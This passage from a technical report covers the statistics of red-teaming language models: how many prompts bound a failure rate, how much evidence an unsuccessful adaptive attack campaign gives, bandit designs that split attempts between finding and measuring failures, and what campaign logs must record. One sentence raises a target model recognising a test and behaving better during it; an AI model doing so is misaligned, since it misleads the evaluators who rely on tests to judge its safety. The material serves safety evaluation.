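| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The last row requires more than the 100,000 prompts that Kaur takes as a practical limit. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough only for the first row. A target with a failure rate of 0.01% would show no failures on it 95% of the time. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the tester can still report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%.

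Real prompt lists contain many variations on the same request, so results for different prompts are not fully independent. With groups of ten similar prompts and a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper limit also applies only to prompts like those on the list.

Importance sampling could in principle extend these limits. If every possible failure were at least 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target, 299 draws from the proposal without a failure would put the target's failure rate below about 2 in a million. But the tester can compute that ratio only for responses that appear, so a run without failures leaves no failures on which to check it.

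### Why a high success rate is not enough

An adaptive campaign can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss, so its failure to find any may be stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on two probabilities. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe target, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by

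$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, an unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by 1/9, which is strong evidence of safety. With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.85$, it multiplies them by only 2/3. If both are 0.9, the result provides no evidence, because the campaign fails equally often against safe and unsafe targets. A success can also be weak evidence. When $q_0=0.85$, it multiplies the odds by only $0.9/0.85\approx1.06$. It still shows that the target can produce the unwanted response, but it hardly helps to distinguish an unsafe target from an acceptable one.

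A published attack success rate is at best an estimate of $q_1$. Kaur recommends measuring $q_1$ on a reference model known to have the weakness, but the team also needs $q_0$, which is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Both are probabilities for a whole campaign, so the team has to rerun the campaign from the start against each reference model.

A few reruns leave a lot of uncertainty about $q_1$ and $q_0$. Suppose ten campaigns against the unsafe reference succeed nine times and ten against the acceptable one succeed once. The 95% intervals are 55% to nearly 100% for $q_1$ and nearly 0% to 45% for $q_0$. With the observed rates, an unsuccessful campaign against the target multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.11. With the lowest $q_1$ and highest $q_0$ in those intervals, it multiplies them by 0.80. Both figures assume the target responds to the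 campaign as an unsafe reference model would. If the target can recognise a test and behave better during it, an unsuccessful campaign is even weaker evidence of safety.

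## Dividing one budget between finding failures and measuring them

Many of the corrections described so far work better if the team sets aside some attempts for measurement, but this leaves fewer for the strongest technique. To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a team has 1,000 attempts and ten techniques. One technique succeeds 60% of the time, and the other nine each succeed 10% of the time. The team spreads a share of the attempts evenly over all ten and uses the rest on the strongest. For now, assume the team already knows which technique is strongest.

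| Share spread evenly | Expected successes | Standard error, each weak technique | Standard error, strong technique | Standard error, equal-mix overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 3.0 points | 4.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 375 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 510 | 6.7 points | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 578 | 13.4 points | 1.6 points | 4.0 points |

If 20% of the budget is spread evenly, each technique gets 20 attempts and the strong one gets another 800. The campaign averages $0.6\times820+0.1\times180=510$ successes, more than three times as many as equal allocation. The standard error for each weak technique rises from 3.0 points to $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/20}$, or 6.7 points, and the standard error of the equal-mix rate doubles. The strong technique's rate becomes more precise, so a team that wants only that rate doesn't have to choose between finding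 failures and measuring them.

Halving the standard error for the weak techniques quadruples the regret. If the team spreads a share $u$ of the budget evenly across the techniques, each weak technique gets $100u$ attempts and has a standard error of $0.03/\sqrt{u}$. The regret is $900u\times0.5=450u$ successes. The standard error times the square root of the regret is therefore $0.03\sqrt{450}=0.64$ for any share.

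### A lower bound on regret and error together

Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that no planner can escape this relation in general, even with the best possible estimator. Let $\nu$ stand for one possible set of true success rates, $R_\nu$ for the regret and $e_\nu$ for the average absolute error in the estimated difference between two techniques. Then

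$$\max_\nu\; e_\nu\sqrt{R_\nu}\;\ge\; c,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the length of the campaign. The maximum covers sets of rates in which the gap between the techniques stays fixed as the campaign gets longer. The argument compares two targets that are hard to tell apart:

1. Technique A has the same rate on both targets. Technique B is worse than A on both, but its rate differs between them by a small amount $d$.
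2. Only attempts with B can distinguish the targets. After $N_B$ such attempts, chance alone moves B's raw rate by something like $1/\sqrt{N_B}$. If $d$ is smaller than that, the two targets produce similar logs, and any estimator will often be wrong by at least $d/2$ on one of them.
3. Each attempt with B loses $\Delta$ successes on average, where $\Delta$ is the gap between A and B. A campaign with regret $R$ therefore makes about $R/\Delta$ attempts with B.
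4. Choosing $d$ close to $\sqrt{\Delta/R}$ gives an error of that size. Multiplying by $\sqrt{R}$ leaves a quantity of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$, which does not shrink however large the regret is.

The regret of a planner like UCB1 grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so on some targets its error can shrink no faster than one over the square root of that logarithm. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million doubles the logarithm, which would reduce an error of that order by only 29%.

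A design is Pareto optimal if no other design improves either regret or error without worsening the other. Simchi-Levi and Wang show that a design is Pareto optimal if and only if $e_\nu\sqrt{R_\nu}$ stays bounded for every set of rates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Once a technique is clearly losing, their design tries it only with a probability proportional to $1/t^\alpha$ on attempt $t$. After $n$ attempts, the design's regret is of order $n^{1-\alpha}$ and its error of order $n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$, again ignoring logarithms. This makes $e_\nu\sqrt{R_\nu}$ constant, so every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, and the team still has to choose one.

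The definition is also too coarse for most red-team decisions because it ignores constant factors. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) defends this convention as standard in bandit theory. Spreading 5% of attempts evenly and spreading all of them evenly both give regret proportional to $n$ and error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The top and bottom rows of the table above are therefore equivalent under the definition, even though one finds nearly four times as many failures as the other.

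Simchi-Levi and Wang ran 1,000 simulated experiments per setting with two options that were very far apart. UCB had the lowest regret, and regret under their design grew almost linearly at $\alpha=0$. With larger $\alpha$, the estimated difference between the options stayed close to the truth on average but varied more from run to run. Equal random assignment gave the most precise estimates.

Later papers extend the bound to settings closer to some red-team systems. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) covers outcomes that change over time. Xie and colleagues cover actions assembled from several parts and find that scoring each part separately makes the estimates more accurate without changing the order of the regret. An attack built from several parts usually gets only one score, which is the harder case. Their model also assumes that the parts'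 contributions add up, which may not be true of attacks.

### Where the bound applies

*Beyond ATE* (2025), which studies A/B tests, proves that for any planner and any set of outcome rates, there is a nearby set on which low regret forces a large error. The worst-case bound is therefore hard to avoid even on a favourable target.

The same paper identifies a minimum level of regret, beyond which giving up more accuracy no longer helps. The 1,000-attempt campaign has such a level once the team has to discover the strong technique for itself. Suppose it tries every technique equally often and then uses only the leader:

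| Initial attempts per technique | Chance of picking the strong technique | Average successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 498 |
| 10 | 97% | 540 |
| 20 | over 99% | 510 |

Cutting the initial stage from ten attempts per technique to five makes the measurements worse and finds fewer failures too.

The bound concerns differences between techniques and assumes that one technique is best throughout. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, cite a result by Duan and colleagues that regret and error can both reach their best possible levels if the participants in an experiment are diverse enough. The equivalent in red teaming would be goals so varied that different techniques work best on different goals. A planner that chose techniques based on the goal would then keep using many of them. But each technique's raw success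 rate would mostly reflect the goals that suit it, so the analyst would need a good model of how success depends on the goal.

Regret is also a doubtful measure of what a red team wants, because the hundredth success with the same weakness counts as much as the first. Suppose each of the ten techniques can expose 20 weaknesses that the others can't, and each success reveals one of those 20 at random. Equal allocation averages 150 successes and reveals about 90 different weaknesses. Spreading only 20% of the budget evenly averages 510 successes but reveals about 37, because the strong technique runs out of new weaknesses and the others get too few attempts. In this case equal allocation, which is best for measurement, is also much better for finding different weaknesses. If all ten techniques exposed the same 20 weaknesses, either allocation would reveal nearly all of them.

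Real campaigns probably lie between these extremes. The aggressive planner on Llama 3 70B, for example, far outdid random combination in successes but not in goals reached. A team that values variety should reward the planner for new failures, because a low-regret planner may not find the most of them.

### The best allocation for measuring an overall rate

If the team's only aim is to estimate the overall rate under a reference mix, it can calculate how to divide the attempts. With $N_k$ attempts for technique $k$, fixed in advance, the variance of the estimate is

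$$\sum_k\frac{w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{N_k}.$$

One more attempt with technique $k$ lowers this by about $w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)/N_k^2$. If that reduction were larger for one technique than for another, moving an attempt between them would help. At the optimum it is therefore equal for all techniques, which gives

$$N_k\;\propto\; w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It gives more attempts to techniques with a large weight in the mix and to those with success rates near 50%, whose results vary most. A planner favours the technique with the highest success rate. If two equally weighted techniques succeed 95% and 50% of the time, Neyman allocation gives the stronger one only 30% of attempts, while a planner would give it nearly all of them.

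*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out how to collect data that an analyst will later reweight. It studies recommendation systems, but the problem is the same in red-teaming. For plain IPW, the best selection probabilities are proportional to $w_k\sqrt{p_k}$. This rule gives strong techniques a larger share of attempts than Neyman allocation does, because plain IPW does not adjust for chance variation in the number of attempts each technique receives. The table applies both rules to the 1,000-attempt campaign and compares them with the long-run balance for UCB1. The standard errors are for raw rates averaged with equal weights.

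| Allocation | Attempts with the strong technique | Attempts with each weak one | Expected successes | Standard error, equal-mix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 150 | 1.02 points |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$ | 154 | 94 | 177 | 1.01 points |
| Proportional to $\sqrt{p_k}$ | 214 | 87 | 207 | 1.02 points |
| UCB1, approximate | 697 | 34 | 449 | 1.56 points |

Equal allocation is a poor choice here because making 214 attempts with the strong technique gives the same precision and 57 more successes. Douglas and colleagues prove a general version of this for IPW. Choosing techniques with their probabilities, rather than drawing directly from the reference mix, gives an estimate that is at least as precise and produces at least as many successes on average. In this example, the IPW estimate's standard error falls from 1.13 points to 1.04.

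These gains depend on knowing the success rates, which the campaign is meant to estimate. If the team knows the reference mix but nothing about the rates, Douglas and colleagues show that sampling in proportion to the mix minimizes the worst-case error. If it knows neither, uniform sampling is safest. A team that expects to evaluate several mixes should replace $w_k$ with the square root of the average of $w_k^2$ across those mixes. A technique with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 in two equally important mixes would get a weight of 0.36, above its average of 0.30.

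The rule can do harm when the rates are estimates. A technique with a true rate of 10% has no successes in 20 attempts about 12% of the time, and either formula would then exclude it permanently because its estimated rate is zero. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling noisy estimates toward their average before using them, by an amount that depends on how noisy they are.

In their most striking simulation, the analyst wants the average success rate of the ten best actions out of 10,000. A thousand observations of the ten actions with the highest estimated rates gave as accurate an answer as 100,000 observations of actions chosen uniformly at random. This gap is unsurprising, because uniform selection picks one of the ten best only once in 1,000 tries on average. The estimated rates used to choose the ten actions must also be decent, because the IPW estimate counts any of the ten best actions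 missing from the selective log as zero.

In a short campaign, leaving out a technique can reduce the total error, because a tiny selection probability produces very large weights. Douglas and colleagues show that including a technique definitely helps if its selection probability exceeds $1/(p_k(n+1))$, where $p_k$ is its success rate and $n$ is the number of attempts in the campaign. If a technique succeeds 10% of the time and the campaign has 1,000 attempts, the threshold is about 1%, which gives the team about one expected success with that technique.

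### Designs that reserve attempts for measurement

Several designs keep a planner from completely abandoning weak techniques. In the table, each design reserves a similar number of the campaign's 1,000 attempts, and the planner is assumed to use the strong technique for the rest.

| Design | What it provides | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Selection probability of at least 2% for every technique | Usable weights throughout | 90 |
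| Uniform choice on 20% of attempts, planner on the rest | Usable weights, plus a random sample that needs none | 90 |
| Uniform choice with probability $t^{-0.24}$ on attempt $t$ | Intervals that allow stopping at any time | 112 |
| 20 initial attempts per technique, then the leader only | Ordinary intervals from the first 200 attempts | 90 |
| Free search, then 20 fresh attempts per technique | Ordinary intervals from the last 200 attempts | 90 |
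| Free search, then 200 fresh attempts with the winner | An ordinary interval for the winner only | 0 |

Most of the losses are the same across designs because they depend only on how many attempts go to weak techniques. The team should therefore choose a design based on what it needs from the data.

A floor and a uniform share can produce identical probabilities, but they behave differently when techniques are close. A floor changes nothing until the planner's own probability drops below it. A uniform share always moves some attempts away from the planner's choice, and it works with planners such as UCB that have no probabilities of their own. If the planner's probability for a technique is $e_t^{\text{plan}}(k)$, the combined probability with $K$ techniques is

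$$e_t(k)=\frac{\delta_t}{K}+(1-\delta_t)\,e_t^{\text{plan}}(k),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the probability of a uniform choice. On each attempt, the expected loss is $\delta_t$ times the gap between the planner's success rate and the average over all techniques.

Liang and Bojinov first presented this mixture in 2023 as the Mixture Adaptive Design. In *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), they prove that if $\delta_t$ shrinks more slowly than $t^{-1/4}$, a confidence sequence for the difference between two techniques is valid in long campaigns and keeps narrowing. This holds with almost any planner, even if success rates change. Hadad and colleagues allow selection probabilities to fall faster, but their intervals are for a campaign of fixed length.

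If the share of uniform choices shrinks at the fastest rate that Liang and Bojinov suggest, $\delta_t=t^{-0.24}$, these choices make up 25% of a 1,000-attempt campaign, 14% of 10,000 attempts and 5% of a million. Intervals that allow stopping at any time are also wider. With a constant 20% uniform share, their formula gives about ±24 percentage points for the difference between the strong technique and a weak one after 1,000 attempts, while an ordinary IPW interval would be about ±15 points.

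Liang and Bojinov tested the design with Thompson sampling on two options over 10,000 steps, with 100 runs per setting. The design's confidence sequences had the right coverage and were nearly as narrow as those from uniform assignment, while average reward approached that of plain Thompson sampling. When the options differed, plain Thompson sampling had poor coverage, and many of its runs never detected the difference. They recommend a constant $\delta_t$ when learning matters most. When effects may be small, they suggest keeping it constant at first and reducing it later, because early results are weak evidence of which option is better.

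The timing of the reserved attempts matters if the target can change. An initial stage measures the target at the start of the campaign, and confirmation measures it at the end. Only attempts reserved throughout the campaign can show a change while it is running. For a team that will report only the winner, confirmation uses the least budget, since its fresh attempts remove selection bias and still find failures. In the example, 200 fresh attempts estimate the winner's rate with a standard error of 3.5 points.

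*Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits* (2026), first published in 2017, lets the team set the balance directly by choosing a score that combines reward and estimation error. The planner repeatedly estimates which allocation would maximise that score and adjusts the actual counts toward it. This suits a team that can say how many successes it would trade for a point of accuracy.

### What simulations show about the trade-off

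Skipping these precautions can do great harm even with two options. *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of 5,000 experiments per setting, each with 785 participants. The simulations measured how often a standard test reported a difference when both options succeeded 50% of the time (false positives) and when the rates were 55% and 45% (power).

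| Assignment and test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, standard test | 5.0% | 81.2% |
| Thompson sampling, standard test | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$, standard test | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| Thompson sampling, IPW estimates | 11.0% | 35.9% |
| Thompson sampling, test calibrated by simulating the planner | 4.5% | 17.4% |

Thompson sampling more than doubled the false positives and missed more real differences. Correcting the analysis afterwards did not restore the lost power, because most participants had already gone to one option. Uneven allocation was also a problem in a real classroom experiment with three kinds of homework help, where Thompson sampling assigned 60 students to one kind, six to another and two to the third. The average ratings were 0.79, 0.58 and 0.25, but the tests could not establish a difference. The researchers had given each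 rating ten times its normal weight, which made the algorithm favor one kind of help unusually fast.

Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, compared three ways of adding exploration to Thompson sampling. The first chooses uniformly a fixed share of the time, and the second sets a minimum probability for each option. The third, PostDiff, chooses uniformly with a probability equal to the current chance that the two options differ by less than a set threshold, so it explores most when the choice hardly matters. The researchers tuned the three methods to have similar false-positive rates and averaged the results over two sample sizes and a range of gaps between the options.

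| Design | Power | Average reward | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 93.0% | 0.500 | 5.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 80.0% | 0.620 | 13.9% |
| Thompson with a uniform share | 87.2% | 0.591 | 7.5% |
| Thompson with a floor | 83.6% | 0.596 | 7.3% |
| PostDiff | 91.9% | 0.600 | 7.4% |

A uniform share gave more power than a floor but slightly less reward. The researchers explain that a floor adds little exploration when the options are close, because the planner's allocation seldom falls that low. PostDiff kept most of the power of uniform assignment and most of the reward of Thompson sampling. However, if an option has a very unlucky start, the gap looks large, uniform exploration nearly stops, and the option has little chance to recover. The main results also cover only two options, while a red team may have dozens.

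Adaptive selection can even help when the question is about the strong options. In another simulation from the same paper, the researchers tested whether each of three options had a rate above 50%. Uniform assignment needed 130 participants to reach the target power, while the three modified versions of Thompson sampling needed 115 to 118. A red team faces a similar question when it wants to know which techniques exceed some threshold of concern.

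A longer campaign can also make up for lost power. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, ask how many participants each design needs to reach 80% power with 5% false positives. They simulated six versions of a message to students, with exam scores as the reward:

| Design | Participants needed | Average exam score |
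|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 906 | 81.00% |
| 30% uniform, 70% Thompson sampling | 1,338 | 81.85% |
| Thompson sampling | 4,186 | 82.51% |

With a standard test, Thompson sampling appeared to need only 2,767 participants, but its false-positive rate was then 7.2%. The correction calibrates the test by simulating the planner on equally good options, as Williams and colleagues did, but estimates the outcomes from the log. In one comparison, with true rates of 60% and 40% and 200 participants, it had 52% power under Thompson sampling, much better than the 17.4% the earlier version had in the 785-participant problem. Uniform assignment has about 80% power in both problems. Neither paper explains the improvement.

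To choose between designs of different lengths, Li, Rafferty and colleagues score each one by

$$F=\frac{R}{T}-w\ln T,$$

where $R$ here means total reward, $T$ is the number of participants, and $w$ is the cost of adding one participant, in units of reward. A longer experiment gets a better score only if each extra participant brings in at least $w$ more than the current average reward. At $w=0.01$, the mixed design scores 0.7465 and the other two about 0.742. When extra participants cost almost nothing, plain Thompson sampling wins, and when they are expensive, uniform assignment does well. For a red team, $w$ is the number of additional successes that would justify one more attempt. The calculation also needs a guess at how far apart the techniques are, since that determines how many attempts the test requires.

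### What a log must record

Most of the methods in this report fail for lack of information that the system had during the campaign and did not save. These fields cover them:

| Field | What the analyst uses it for |
|---|---|
| Every attempt in order, with its time, including deleted and repeated attempts | Replaying the planner and counting failures correctly |
| Technique and goal, with the version of each | Separating techniques that changed, and applying a reference mix |
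| Techniques eligible at that step | Telling an excluded technique from an unlucky one |
| Selection probability of every eligible technique and of the goal | IPW, AIPW and adaptively weighted estimates |
| Whether the planner, a uniform draw or a person made the choice | Isolating the random sample and finding overrides |
| The planner's exact rule, constants, starting values, update delays and random seed | Simulation-based tests and intervals |
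| Full response, score and judge version, plus any human labels and how the team sampled them | Correcting for the judge's errors |
| Target version and settings | Detecting changes during the campaign |
| Stopping rule, and why work on each goal ended | Correcting for early stopping |
| Reference mix and planned comparisons, saved before the first attempt | Ruling out a choice of estimand after seeing the results |

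The log should include the probabilities of the techniques that the planner did not choose, because the adaptively weighted estimate for a technique uses that technique's probability on every attempt, including attempts that went to other techniques. For ten techniques and 1,000 attempts, that is only 10,000 numbers.

With a mixture design, the system must save the combined probability of each choice. If UCB makes 80% of the choices and always picks the strong technique, that technique's combined probability is 0.82. If the technique succeeds 60% of the time, recording UCB's own probability of 1 instead would lower the IPW estimate to about 49%.

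You can catch many such mistakes by checking that the sum of a technique's recorded probabilities over the campaign roughly equals the number of times it was used. If a technique has a 0.02 probability of being chosen on each of 1,000 attempts, its expected count is 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If the log contains 45 uses, the recorded probabilities are almost certainly wrong.
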